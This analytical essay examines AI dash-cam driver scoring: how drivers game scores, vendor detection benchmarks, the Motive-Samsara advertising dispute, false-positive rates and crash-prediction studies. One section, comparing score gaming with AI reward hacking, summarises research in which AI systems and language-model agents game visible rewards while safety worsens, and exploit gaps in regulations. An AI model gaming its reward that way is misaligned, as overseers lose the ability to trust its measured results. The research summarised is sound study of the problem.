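Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule leads people to improve and when it leads them to game the score. In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. One unit of effort spent studying raises both marks by 2. A unit spent cheating on the test raises only the test mark, by 3, and a unit spent copying homework answers raises only the homework mark, by 3. Although cheating and copying each raise a single mark faster than studying does, the teacher can make studying the best choice by weighting the two marks suitably.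 To match one unit of studying, a student would need two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying, or one and a third units in total.

If students could replace one unit of studying with less than one unit of other effort and earn the same marks, no grading rule that rewards higher marks could get them to spend all their effort on studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any such rule can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. So if gaming raises a driver's score more than careful driving does under every set of weights, a more complicated formula based on the same events won't help. The fleet would have to count something else or make gaming harder.

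In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define a rule as encouraging improvement if people's responses to it raise the true outcome on average, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. They show that even a rule based on a symptom can bring improvement if changing the cause is the easiest way to change the symptom. Hard braking is largely a symptom, often of driving too close, and the braking itself may prevent a crash. A bonus for fewer hard brakes makes the roads safer only if drivers respond by changing what leads to the braking.

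Their main theorem is that designing rules that lead people to improve is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome. A fleet therefore cannot know whether a bonus for fewer hard brakes will prevent crashes just because drivers who brake hard crash more often.

### The amber light, with numbers

A hypothetical driver covers 400 miles a week on local roads and brakes hard 12 times, or 3 times per 100 miles. The employer offers a $30 weekly bonus for braking hard at most 2 times per 100 miles. The driver values an hour of their time at $20 and could reach the target in three ways. The costs are invented, but the braking rates are the California averages for local roads and motorways in Google's Android Auto data.

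The first two methods each remove four hard brakes. Leaving more space takes 30 extra minutes a week. Going through amber lights instead of braking for them saves 6 minutes a week but adds what the driver estimates is $5 a week in expected fines and crash losses. The third method keeps all 12 hard brakes and adds about 235 motorway miles, at 0.3 hard brakes per 100 miles. That makes about 12.7 hard brakes in 635 miles, or 2 per 100.

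| Method | Weekly cost to the driver | Crash risk per mile on the old route |
|---|---|---|
| Leave more space | $10 in time, less $2 for a lower chance of a crash: $8 | Falls |
| Go through amber lights | $5 in expected losses, less $2 in time saved: $3 | Rises |
| Add motorway miles, unpaid | Almost 4 hours: $78 | Unchanged |
| Add motorway miles, as a paid run | The trouble of asking the dispatcher: $1 | Unchanged |

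The driver asks for the motorway run or, if there isn't one, drives through amber lights. Raising the bonus to $60 wouldn't change this, because the size of the bonus only affects whether the driver tries to raise the score. The driver chooses how to raise it based on how much trouble each option is.

Small changes in those costs can reverse the choice. If a driver estimates the expected losses from amber lights at $15, that method costs $13, and the driver will leave more space instead. A driver on hourly pay will also leave more space, because lost minutes cost that driver nothing. Leaving space then saves $2 a week, so it is worthwhile even without the bonus.

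The motorway run makes the score misleading. Suppose the driver has 4 crashes per million miles on local roads and 1 per million on the motorway. The extra miles lower the average to about 2.9, but the driver is exactly as safe as before on either road and can expect about 15 percent more crashes a week because of the added driving. If a colleague used to drive the run, the fleet's overall risk doesn't change, and the colleague's score falls.

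The employer could try Kleinberg and Raghavan's remedy and score close following as well. Suppose the same $8 worth of extra space also removes six close-following events. A driver could remove those six without driving more safely by dropping back for a moment whenever the system's timer is about to run out, which costs $6 in bother. Gaming both measures would then cost $9, more than leaving space, so leaving space can be the best way to earn points. This holds only if the six close-following events are worth between about 1.7 and 3 times as many points as the four hard brakes. Below that range, driving through amber lights earns more points per dollar than leaving space, and above it, the timer trick does. If the timer trick cost only $4, gaming both measures would cost $7, and no weights would work.

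An employer rarely knows these costs, which differ between drivers. The example also assumes that drivers work out the cheapest option and act on it, but real drivers act out of habit, make mistakes and may never look at their score.

### The comparison with reward hacking in AI

In reward hacking, an AI system learns to earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game. The reward was the game's points, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finish the race.

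They connect such failures to the multitask model. Nobody can write an employment contract, or a reward for an AI system, that covers every situation. In one of their examples, designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for making room for other drivers. A strong reward for speed could therefore make the car less considerate, just as a bonus for test scores could make teachers neglect writing.

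Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the same idea into an index of distortion. For a quality that the evaluation counts, the index is λ × (r/w) + (1 − λ), where r is the quality's weight in the evaluation, w is its true importance, and λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives behaviour. For a quality that the evaluation leaves out, the index is 1 − λ, so the quality keeps a fifth of its proper weight at λ = 0.8 and four-fifths at λ = 0.2. They prove that some distortion is inevitable as long as the evaluation is incomplete and has any influence on behaviour. The proof doesn't show that the distortion is large, and Wang and Huang accept that uncounted qualities suffer less when they improve along with counted ones.

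Recent experiments with language models show a similar gap between a score and the goal behind it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, agents earned high visible rewards while doing worse on safety goals that the reward left out. Further training on the visible reward increased it without improving safety, and sometimes made safety worse. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* compares reward hacking to teaching to the test, and reports that models trained in regulated settings can learn to exploit gaps in the regulations.

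Driver scoring and reward hacking share a basic structure, in which a measure covers part of a goal and whoever it rewards can adapt to it. In reward hacking the AI system adapts to the measure, while in a scored fleet the AI does the measuring and people adapt. More accurate cameras would reduce false positives, but even with a perfect camera, a driver who goes through an amber light would get credit for not braking hard.

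People also have their own reasons to avoid a crash. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that a driver and a car insurer both want to avoid an accident, and that their own model assumes no such shared interest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point with a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes and knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't account for vases. A person whose contract also left out vases would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer might charge for it and that other people would disapprove. Similarly, drivers will brake for a pedestrian no matter how many points they lose. These reasons limit how far most drivers will go for a score, but they protect less against small risks that almost always turn out fine, such as driving through one more amber light.

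A driver also faces less pressure to optimise a score than an AI system does in training. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete goal without limit eventually makes overall value arbitrarily low. But a driver gets one noisy score a week and can't practise the same junction thousands of times, as an AI system can. The paper also finds that results can improve when people update the goal along the way, as a fleet can do by revising its scoring rules.

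### Four predictions

Researchers have tested part of this theory on people, though not on drivers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app recorded how they used their phones and paid them if it classified them as, for example, high earners. People mostly changed behaviours that took little effort, such as sending texts, and had more trouble changing how many calls and texts they received. When participants knew the rule, ordinary prediction rules became 23 percent less accurate on average, while rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change became about 8 percent less accurate. Driving scores may stay more accurate than this, because following too closely causes crashes, whereas phone habits don't cause high earnings.

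Applied to safety scores, the theory makes four predictions:

1. Scored behaviour improves more than unscored behaviour. This should show most clearly where the two compete for a driver's time. If a bonus for smooth braking also led to more careful inspections, it would count against the prediction.

2. A correlation that researchers find when nothing is at stake weakens once pay depends on it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* describes the reason: the more a decision responds to people's data, the more they manipulate it and the less it reveals. But a weaker correlation doesn't prove gaming. If a bonus got every driver to leave plenty of space, the remaining differences in hard braking would mostly be luck, and the correlation with crashes would fall while the roads got safer. Only the crash rate itself can tell these cases apart.

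3. Effort goes to the cheapest way of raising the score. For some drivers that will be safer driving, and for others it may be an easier route or an appeal against every flag. Where drivers do game their scores, the methods should be the ones that cost little time and carry little immediate danger.

4. The score drifts towards what its buyer pays for. This goes a step beyond the published models by treating the vendor as the worker in the multitask problem. A fleet can easily see whether scores are rising and drivers have stopped complaining, but it may need years of crash records to see whether the score tracks risk. A vendor that competes for contracts therefore has more reason to work on what the fleet can see. If a buyer paid for accurate crash predictions and checked them against claims, the same reasoning would predict a more accurate score.

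## Detection tests: how often the cameras are right

An AI dash cam can miss a phone in the driver's hand or flag one that isn't there. Vendors have paid for well-publicised tests of how often their cameras catch unsafe behaviour, but those tests provide little information about wrong flags, the errors that lower a careful driver's score.

### The Virginia Tech benchmark

In 2023 Motive hired the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, a university research centre, to compare Motive's camera with Samsara's and Lytx's. Motive chose the behaviours to test, and two subject-matter experts and a statistician developed and approved the test design. Camden and colleagues at the institute bought new cameras, had a professional install all three in one truck, and ran the tests on a closed track in dry weather.

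One driver acted out six behaviours. For the phone call, he spent six seconds glancing down to dial and then held the phone to his ear for 30 seconds. For the two texting tasks, he looked at the phone for most of 12 seconds, holding it up in one and resting it in his lap in the other. He also followed a car at a gap of about one second, rolled past a stop sign at 15 mph, and drove without a seat belt. He did each one 15 times by day, 15 at night and 9 at twilight, while the researchers rotated the cameras through three positions on the windscreen. That made 39 runs per behaviour and 234 per camera.

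The main results are the shares of runs in which the camera gave the right alert in the cab:

| Staged behaviour | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% |
| Texting, phone held up | 92% | 47% | 18% |
| Texting, phone in lap | 53% | 15% | 8% |
| Close following | 67% | 18% | 28% |
| Rolling stop | 77% | 0% | alert switched off |
| No seat belt | 100% | alert not properly enabled | 100% |

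Motive's camera did best on all four behaviours for which every camera had an active alert. The size of its lead is less certain. For example, Motive's camera was 7 times as likely as Lytx's to catch texting in the lap, but with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.3 to 21.6. Light also made a large difference. Lytx's camera caught 73 percent of phone calls by day and none at night or twilight. Moving a camera slightly left or right changed some results, although all three positions met the vendors' installation rules.

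Some cameras that gave no alert may have been correctly following the vendor's own threshold. For example, if the truck drifted back to 1.1 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, it was too far back to trigger an alert under the limit that Motive and Samsara used at the time. Lytx's rule was much stricter, so nearly every close-following run should have set off its alert, but only 28 percent did.

Safety scores generally depend on the events that reach the fleet's dashboard, and two of the systems sent far fewer events there than they detected. Not counting runs that produced only an in-cab alert, 5 percent of phone calls reached Lytx's dashboard, 18 percent reached Samsara's and 95 percent reached Motive's. Camden and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a test of accuracy, because a vendor may choose to report a behaviour only when the driver repeats it. But the same driving would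 have left very different records with the three vendors. Motive's system also logged every close-following run but warned the driver in only two-thirds of them, so a driver could have lost points without hearing an alert.

In a second phase, 188 commercial drivers and driver coaches rated video, images and alert sounds from the three systems under code names. Sixty-four percent gave Motive's night clip a good rating, compared with 46 percent for Lytx's and 31 percent for Samsara's. Clear video helps a manager check a flag, but these ratings don't measure how often the flags were right.

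The track test couldn't show how often the cameras give false alerts either. The driver misbehaved in every run, so a camera that sounded every alert all the time would have scored 100 percent. Measuring false alerts would take many hours of ordinary driving, with people doing things like scratching an ear or eating a sandwich. According to Fleet Maintenance's *All AI dashcams the true winner in technology comparison study* (2023), Virginia Tech noticed no false alerts but said it had not designed the study to measure them.

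Lytx made this objection when the results came out. Jim Brady, a Lytx vice president, told Fleet Maintenance that a device could catch more events "at the expense of being significantly noisier", and said his company's customers get precision of 95 percent or better. That figure is Lytx's own, and it is consistent with the poor track results because precision doesn't count missed behaviour. Reducing false alerts can also mean detecting less. Lytx had switched off its rolling-stop alert for all customers because it produced too many false alerts, so Virginia Tech had no Lytx rolling-stop detection to test.

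### What Motive advertised

On 25 July 2023, Motive announced that in a study its camera had alerted drivers to unsafe behaviour 86 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for Samsara's and 32 percent for Lytx's. Motive's later *Fleet dash cam comparison* gives 81, 26 and 34 percent for the same study.

The report doesn't contain either set of overall rates, but its results by behaviour make it possible to work out where most of them came from. These are simple averages across behaviours:

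| What counts | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the cab or on the dashboard, all six behaviours, inactive alerts as zero | 86% | 21% | 32% |
| The same, leaving out each vendor's inactive alert | 86% | 26% | 38% |
| Alerts in the cab only, all six behaviours, inactive alerts as zero | 81% | 20% | 30% |
| The same, leaving out each vendor's inactive alert | 81% | 24% | 36% |
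| Alerts in the cab only, four behaviours with all alerts active | 77% | 30% | 21% |

The first row matches the 2023 announcement, so Motive's average seems to have counted Samsara's seat-belt alert and Lytx's rolling-stop alert as failing every time, even though neither was active. The announcement disclosed that Lytx had turned its alert off, but Virginia Tech learned about the problem with Samsara's seat-belt alert only after the study.

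The three revised percentages don't seem to come from one consistent method. Motive explains that it removed the seat-belt task from Samsara's overall percentage, which accounts for the rise from 21 to 26. Motive's own drop from 86 to 81 fits a switch to counting only in-cab alerts, since its result for close following then falls from 100 percent to 67. But Samsara's 26 fits only if dashboard events still count, and none of these methods gives 34 for Lytx.

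The last row is the fairest comparison because it covers only the three phone tasks and close following. Motive's camera still gave about 2.6 times as many alerts as Samsara's and 3.7 times as many as Lytx's, but Samsara's moves from last place to second. In Work Truck's *Motive Launches AI-powered Repeated Lane Swerving Detection and Other AI Capabilities*, Motive's later claim covers only four behaviours, with a reduced figure of "two to four times more often".

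### The arbitration

Samsara sued Motive in January 2024 over patents and Motive's advertising. Motive moved the non-patent claims into confidential arbitration. The hearings took place in August 2025, and on 3 February 2026 the arbitrator awarded Samsara damages and a permanent injunction, according to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive's marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026). Samsara disclosed the amount, $30.3 million, in its annual report on 16 March, according to Transport Topics' *Motive Faces $30M Arbitration Loss but Wins ITC Patent Case*.

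Motive claimed that tests by Virginia Tech and the research firm Strategy Analytics showed its camera to be three to four times more "successful, accurate and speedy" than Samsara's in detecting unsafe driving. A correction now on Motive's product page, *AI Dashcam*, states that an arbitrator ruled these claims "literally false" under US false advertising law. In an email quoted in FleetOwner's *Both Motive and Samsara share wins and losses in ongoing legal battle*, Motive's chief executive told employees that the company no longer uses the studies.

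The ruling concerned what Motive said about the tests and did not find that Virginia Tech misreported its results. The arbitrator's reasons are sealed, and the case also included allegations about access to Samsara's platform, so the public can't tell how much of the $30.3 million was for advertising.

The report gives grounds to doubt all three adjectives. Motive's camera succeeded in giving alerts more often than Samsara's, but the ratio ranged from 2.0 for texting with the phone held up to 3.7 for close following. Accuracy would have to include false positives, which the study didn't examine in depth. The claim about speed is the weakest. For phone calls, Motive's own comparison page lists an average alert time of 7.5 seconds for its camera and 5.5 seconds for Samsara's. The report's table of alert times can't be used to check this, because its phone-call figures are identical to its texting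 figures, apparently by mistake. Motive's camera was significantly faster only on close following, at about 15 seconds against 26, and the two vendors' rules required different waits.

Samsara has also claimed that the cameras in the tests had safety features disabled. The seat-belt alert is a confirmed example. The rolling-stop alert may be another. Samsara's camera caught none of 39 rolling stops, even though the truck went through at 15 mph and the alert's threshold was 10, but the detector may also have failed. Camden and colleagues had asked each vendor to verify that the relevant alerts were working, and they acknowledge that unknown faults could have lowered the results. In the latest revision of the report, from October 2025, Virginia Tech warns that the study did not assess whether any camera was better or made driving safer. The companies are still in court over other claims, and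 Samsara filed a new patent complaint in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Samsara Adds Claims to Motive Safety Patent Dispute (Correct)* (2026).

The earlier test is another reason to be careful with overall rates. Motive's *Strategy Analytics*, an announcement of the 2022 results, gives detection rates of 89 percent for Motive, 61 percent for Lytx and 15 percent for Samsara. Lytx's rate was almost twice the rate in Motive's summary of the Virginia Tech study a year later. The cameras may have changed in between, but the choice of behaviours, settings and counting rules could easily change a result this much.

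### The Nauto test

Nauto, another camera vendor, paid Virginia Tech for a similar test of its own camera. Nauto (2025) reports that the camera, tested between September and December 2024, caught 100 percent of phone calls, texting with the phone held up, and texting in the lap. It lists these results beside the 2023 rates for Motive, Samsara and Lytx.

Fleet Maintenance's *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study* reports the other results. The camera caught every seat-belt violation. It caught all rolling stops by day and 90 percent at night. It caught only 40 percent of close following by day and 60 percent at night, apparently because of a setup fault. When Virginia Tech repeated that test, the camera caught 100 percent. The retest was reasonable, but the 2023 report includes no retest of Samsara's seat-belt alert, which also had a setup problem.

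The comparison favours Nauto in other ways. Its camera was tested more than a year after the others, stayed in one position on the windscreen, and wasn't tested at twilight, when Motive's camera did worst on phone calls. Each behaviour was tested 10 times by day and 10 times at night. A camera that catches 86 percent of phone use would catch all 20 instances about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect score in 20 runs doesn't establish that a camera almost never misses.

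Work Truck's *Nauto Demonstrates Strong Performance in Distracted Driving Detection and Alert Timing* (2025) called the study "independent" without mentioning that Nauto had paid for it, and described the tests as "real-world driving" although they took place on a test track. Like those of the 2023 benchmark, the published results cover how many staged behaviours the camera caught and how quickly, but give no precision figure.

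### Why a good detector can produce mostly wrong flags

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce many wrong flags if the behaviour it looks for is uncommon. Suppose a driver is using a phone in 1 percent of driving moments. The camera catches 95 percent of those moments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In 10,000 moments:

- The driver uses a phone in 100, and the camera flags 95 of them.
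- The driver does not use a phone in 9,900, and the camera flags 99 of them.
- The camera produces 194 flags, of which 95 are right. Its precision is 49 percent.

In general, if p is the share of moments with a phone, s the share of those that the camera catches, and f the share of phone-free moments that it wrongly flags:

Precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The track tests measured something close to s. They didn't measure f, and p was 100 percent because every run contained the behaviour. With p at 1 percent and s at 95 percent, f makes an enormous difference:

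| Share of phone-free moments wrongly flagged | Wrong flags in 10,000 moments | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 9% |
| 2% | 198 | 32% |
| 1% | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.02% | 2 | 98% |

This is why the industry's statements about false positives are hard to interpret. Sean Ritchie, a Solera executive, told Transport Topics that the best AI-only systems have 2 to 10 percent false positives, but he didn't specify what the percentage was of. Precision would be 90 to 98 percent if he meant a share of flags, but between 9 and 32 percent in this example if he meant a share of phone-free moments. In the second case, a fleet's safety staff would spend most of their time on incorrect flags.

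In FleetOwner's *Are artificial safety nets setting you up for a fall?* (2025), Ritchie put false positives at about 10 percent for the best systems and higher for most. He probably meant that one flag in ten is wrong, since he added that safety teams can't "waste 10% of your time." That would take a very good detector. In the example, 90 percent precision requires the camera to classify about 99.9 percent of phone-free moments correctly. One way to reach that accuracy is to flag a phone only after it has been visible for several seconds, since a hand that looks like a phone in one video frame may not in the next. However, the camera then misses shorter glances.

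Precision also depends on how often the driver uses a phone. If the detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of phone-free moments checks two drivers for 10,000 moments each, their results can differ widely. A driver who uses a phone 5 percent of the time gets 570 flags, of which 475 are right. A driver who never touches a phone gets 100 flags, all of them wrong. A score based on these flags would still rank the two correctly. But a manager who knew only that 71 percent of all the flags were right would be wrong to assume that most of the second driver's flags were probably right.

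If coaching works, a camera's precision can fall even though the camera hasn't changed. Suppose phone use drops from 1 percent of moments to 0.1 percent. The same detector now produces about 9 or 10 correct flags for every 100 wrong ones, so its precision drops from 49 percent to 9 percent. The roads are safer, but about nine in ten of the flags drivers get are mistakes. In its response to the 2023 benchmark, Lytx warned that drivers who hear too many false alerts may start to ignore the real ones.

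Vendors are still working to reduce false alarms. In April 2026, Work Truck reported that the camera company LightMetrics had launched cloud software that filters alerts before they reach a manager. This could keep false alarms off a driver's record, but the software works after the camera has raised the alert, so the driver may still get an unnecessary warning in the cab.

### Research on distraction and drowsiness detectors

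Studies of prototypes suggest what causes errors in the software. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) describes a system that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate how open a person's eyes are from the ratio of each eye's height to its width. The system sounds an alert when the ratio stays low. In sessions with 10 users, it was right 92 percent of the time. It gave false alarms in 6 percent of instances under good lighting, most often when people covered part of their face with a hand or looked down, and it missed drowsiness in about 3 percent of cases.

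Drivers rub their faces and look down at instruments, so these mistakes could easily occur on the road. If the 6 percent applied to stretches of alert driving, and a driver was drowsy 1 percent of the time, only about one alert in seven would be right. This calculation relies on a small prototype test, so it isn't an estimate for commercial cameras, which may combine several signs of fatigue.

Distraction detectors also have trouble with new drivers and vehicles. *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (2025) describes a system with 95.6 percent accuracy on a standard dataset with only 10 categories of behaviour. The review also discusses work in which detectors trained on one dataset worked less well on another, even when the type of distraction and the camera angle were the same. High accuracy on one set of recordings is therefore weak evidence of accuracy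 in another fleet, where the drivers, cabs and light will be different.

### Whether some drivers get more wrong flags

An average error rate can hide large differences between drivers. Suppose a fleet of 100 drivers gets 1,000 flags a month and 95 percent are right. If the 50 wrong flags were spread evenly, each driver would get one every two months. But if the camera were nine times as likely to misread 10 of the drivers, those 10 would get half of those 50, or 2.5 each per month, while the other 90 would each get about one every four months.

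Error rates could plausibly differ between drivers for several reasons. Glasses can reflect light and hide the eyes. A system that judges drowsiness by comparing eye height with eye width may treat naturally narrow eyes as half closed, unless it first learns what is normal for each driver. Darker skin can reduce the contrast in the camera's image when the cab is dim. These are reasons to test for uneven errors, but they don't show how large the differences are in any product on sale.

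The Virginia Tech benchmark used only one driver, a white man who wore glasses in every run. Camden and colleagues point out that they didn't test other races, genders or types of clothing. For the seat-belt runs, the driver wore a white shirt to contrast with the dark belt. The 100 percent rates for Motive and Lytx therefore come from favourable conditions, and a driver in a dark uniform might get a different result.

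A useful test would film many kinds of drivers on ordinary trips, have people check the full recordings, and report wrong flags per hour for each group. Precision alone could mislead here too, because a group that uses phones less will have lower precision even if the camera's error rates are the same for every group. The test should also report missed behaviour, since a camera that often fails to recognise a phone in one group's hands would give that group scores that are too high.

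### Correct detections that blame the wrong person

A camera with no false positives would still make context errors, flagging drivers who weren't at fault. In a hypothetical set of 100 flags for close following, the camera misjudged the distance in two. In another 30, a car had cut in front of the truck, and the truck driver was already easing back when the timer ran out. In the other 68, the driver chose to follow too closely. A detection test would give the camera 98 percent precision, but only 68 percent of the flags show a driver's mistake. Perfect distance measurement would remove the two wrong flags and raise that share to just 69 percent.

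The track tests excluded this problem by design, because the driver was at fault in every run. On the road, the software would need to establish how the gap arose and whether the driver had time to restore it. A road-facing camera can capture some of that, and Netradyne's decision to stop penalising drivers for cut-ins shows that a vendor can account for it in the scoring rule. Other causes are harder to see. A driver who looks down for several seconds may be reading a message that the employer expects drivers to answer on a terminal it installed. The inattention flag would be correct and the safety concern valid, but coaching the driver wouldn't remove the cause.

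It is often unclear whether industry accuracy figures include context errors. Transport Topics, reporting on Ritchie's talk, describes a false positive as the AI finding a concern where there isn't one. That definition could include a hard brake that was justified because another vehicle cut in, while a narrower definition would exclude it. Two vendors could both advertise 95 percent precision even if one counts every real hard brake as correct and the other counts only those the driver could have avoided.

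## Crash statistics: whether scored events predict crashes

Even if the camera records events such as hard braking without error, a driver's score is useful to an employer only if drivers with more events have more crashes, and if the difference comes from how they drive. Several large studies have found a link between events and crashes, but their results differ on which behaviours matter. Most of them can't fully separate the effect of how someone drives from the effect of the roads they drive on.

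### Truck drivers with more events have more crashes

The best evidence about professional drivers comes from Cai and colleagues, who studied 31,828 drivers at one large trucking company. The drivers covered an estimated 2.3 billion miles, compared with about 2 million at most in earlier studies of the question. The trucks recorded four kinds of alert: close following, hard braking, activation of the collision-mitigation system, and activation of the rollover-prevention system.

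The researchers used negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than chance alone would make them:

Expected crashes = miles × exp(β₀ + β₁ × events per 10,000 miles + other factors)

Each extra event therefore multiplies the crash rate by exp(β₁). These are the results, with the range in which the true value lies with 95 percent probability, according to the model:

| One more event per 10,000 miles | Increase in crashes per mile | 95% range |
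|---|---|---|
| Close following | 3.3% | 2.6–4.0% |
| Hard braking | 8.1% | 7.5–8.7% |
| Collision mitigation | 22.2% | 19.8–24.5% |
| Rollover prevention | 50.4% | 41.4–60.0% |
| Any of the four | 8.4% | 8.0–8.8% |

Injuries per mile rose by 8.7 percent for each extra event of any type, with a wider range of 4.8 to 13.6 percent. The pattern was similar across the company's business units and types of driver.

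The increases multiply, so a driver with five more hard brakes per 10,000 miles than a colleague would have about 48 percent more crashes per mile. The absolute difference is still small. An average US trucker who drives 130,000 miles a year has about a 5 percent chance of being in an injury crash that year. If the same increase applied to injury crashes, the chance for the driver with more hard brakes would be about 7 percent.

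The table shows the increase per event, and some events are much more common than others, so it doesn't rank which behaviours matter most. The figures also depend on the threshold. If a company lowered its hard-braking threshold and every driver's count doubled, the increase per event would fall from 8.1 to about 4 percent, even though nobody had changed how they drove. In practice, some drivers' counts would rise more than others. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025) cites research on everyday driving in which moving the threshold changed how drivers ranked.

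Cai and colleagues also didn't test whether events predict later crashes. Their model compares each driver's crash count with that driver's event rate, but doesn't account for which came first. A crash can set off a hard-braking alert, and a driver may brake differently after a crash.

### Why the Waterloo study found only speeding

A University of Waterloo study seems to contradict this result. *Using telematics data to find risky driver behaviour* (Winlaw, Steiner and colleagues, 2019) analysed 28 million trips by about 29,400 insured vehicles. The insurers were in Ontario and Texas, according to the University of Waterloo's *Speed identified as the best predictor of car crashes*. An algorithm searched the data for severe crashes and found 28.

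The researchers matched each crashed vehicle with up to 20 crash-free ones that had similar home and work locations, numbers of trips, trip lengths and driving times. This left 576 vehicles. They compared 24 measures of driving behaviour, six each for speeding, braking, acceleration and cornering, using a method that shrinks weak effects to zero. Only the overall measure of speeding was statistically significant. A driver at the 75th percentile for speeding had about a 53 percent higher crash risk than the median driver. The published standard error implies a range of roughly 20 to 95 percent, which is probably too narrow because the researchers picked this measure out of 24.

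The study found no significant effect of hard braking, but this is weak evidence that hard braking doesn't matter. With 28 crashes, only a large effect would have been statistically significant. If the study measured the effect of braking about as precisely as that of speeding, braking would have had to raise the risk by about 37 percent per standard deviation (a typical difference between drivers) to reach significance. At the national rate, Cai and colleagues' 2.3 billion miles would include about 800 trucks in injury crashes. The difference in sample size alone could explain the conflicting results.

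Winlaw and colleagues compared vehicles that drove in the same areas at similar times, and this matching may also have contributed. In the code that Cai, Yazdi and colleagues published with their paper, the model adjusts for miles, speed, age, gender, business unit and driver type, but not for the roads. Business unit and driver type probably capture some differences in routes, but part of the 8.1 percent for hard braking could still be due to worse roads making drivers both brake hard and crash more.

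The two studies also measured different things. Winlaw and colleagues' braking measure uses a secret formula to add up penalties over all of a vehicle's braking, while the trucking company's system counted separate alerts. When behaviours tend to occur together, Winlaw and colleagues' method tends to keep one and drop the rest, so their speeding result could also reflect late braking.

Cai and colleagues' study is much better evidence about hard braking, but none of its four alerts was for speeding, so it doesn't test the Waterloo finding. Winlaw and colleagues call for validation with other data because theirs included so few crashes.

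### How a dangerous road raises a careful driver's count

Google's January 2026 study, by Li and colleagues, found more crashes on road segments with more hard braking. It covered about 100,000 segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia, and used about ten years of public crash records. The model adjusted for traffic, road type, number of lanes, ramps and curves. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) defines a hard brake as slowing at more than 3 metres per second squared (about 0.31 g), which is slightly gentler than the lowest threshold Motive uses.

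The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking would have 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California.

The freeway merge near San Francisco, where cars brake hard about 70 times as often as on the average California freeway, had more than 80 crashes in ten years. The California coefficient for hard braking would add only about 9 percent to the number of crashes expected there, while the presence of a ramp would multiply that number by about 3.5. In this model, road layout accounts for far more of the merge's crash risk than the braking rate does.

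The braking data came from a single month, September 2025, and the crashes from earlier years. This is reasonable for studying permanent road features such as merges, but it can't show that a rise in hard braking comes before a rise in crashes. Arora and Li also caution that they draw no conclusions about how risky a person's driving is, independent of where they drive.

Street design affects event counts too. In *The Harsh Truth*, La Grotteria, Santi and colleagues (2026) mapped 3.4 million harsh braking and acceleration events onto 24,673 road segments in Milan. After they accounted for traffic, wider streets and streets with crossings or public transport stops had more events, and streets closely lined with buildings had fewer. The severity-weighted event count was 19.5 percent higher beside cycle lanes marked only with paint than beside physically separated cycle paths. A delivery driver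 whose route has many wide streets and bus stops could therefore expect a worse score than a colleague who drives just as well elsewhere. The study didn't compare the events with crashes.

Differences between roads can make scored events predict crashes even in a fleet where everyone drives equally well. Suppose half the drivers work on local roads and half on motorways, and each group brakes hard and crashes at the California average for its type of road. In every million miles, the local drivers brake hard about 30,000 times and have 7.5 crashes, while the motorway drivers brake hard about 3,000 times and have 5.1 crashes. A study of this fleet would correctly find that the drivers who brake hard more often have almost 50 percent more crashes. But if the two groups swapped routes, they would also swap scores and crash rates.

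A fairer score would compare each driver's events with the number that an average driver would have on the same roads. Consider two drivers who each cover 1,000 miles:

| | Mostly mixed roads | Motorway only |
|---|---|---|
| Miles on local roads | 400 | 0 |
| Miles on motorways | 600 | 1,000 |
| Expected hard brakes | 13.8 | 3 |
| Actual hard brakes | 10 | 6 |
| Actual divided by expected | 0.72 | 2.0 |

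An ordinary per-mile score would rank the first driver as worse, even though that driver brakes hard less often than average for those roads and the second brakes hard twice as often as average for theirs. But an average motorway driver, with 3 hard brakes per period, would by chance have 6 or more in about one period in twelve, so the difference would mean little without data from several such periods.

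Adjusting for road type is not enough, because two local roads can differ as much as a local road and a motorway. A good adjustment would also include the particular road segments, the time of day, traffic, weather, and the vehicle and its load, and it must account for distance. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020) describes Canadian insurance data in which drivers with one claim had driven 14,155 km on average, compared with 7,555 km for those without a claim. Ranking people by their number of events or crashes therefore partly reflects how far they drive.

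Adjusting scores for the road doesn't make the road safer, but if a route produces many hard brakes whoever drives it, the fleet can change the route or the delivery times. Data like Google's would help most with these changes.

### Whether near-crashes resemble serious crashes

Even a score that adjusted perfectly for roads might count events with different causes from fatal crashes. Knipling's *Naturalistic Driving Events* makes this argument about safety-critical events in studies that film everyday driving. These events are mostly evasive manoeuvres such as hard braking and swerving, and almost none are crashes. One large truck study recorded 2,197 events, only four of which involved any contact.

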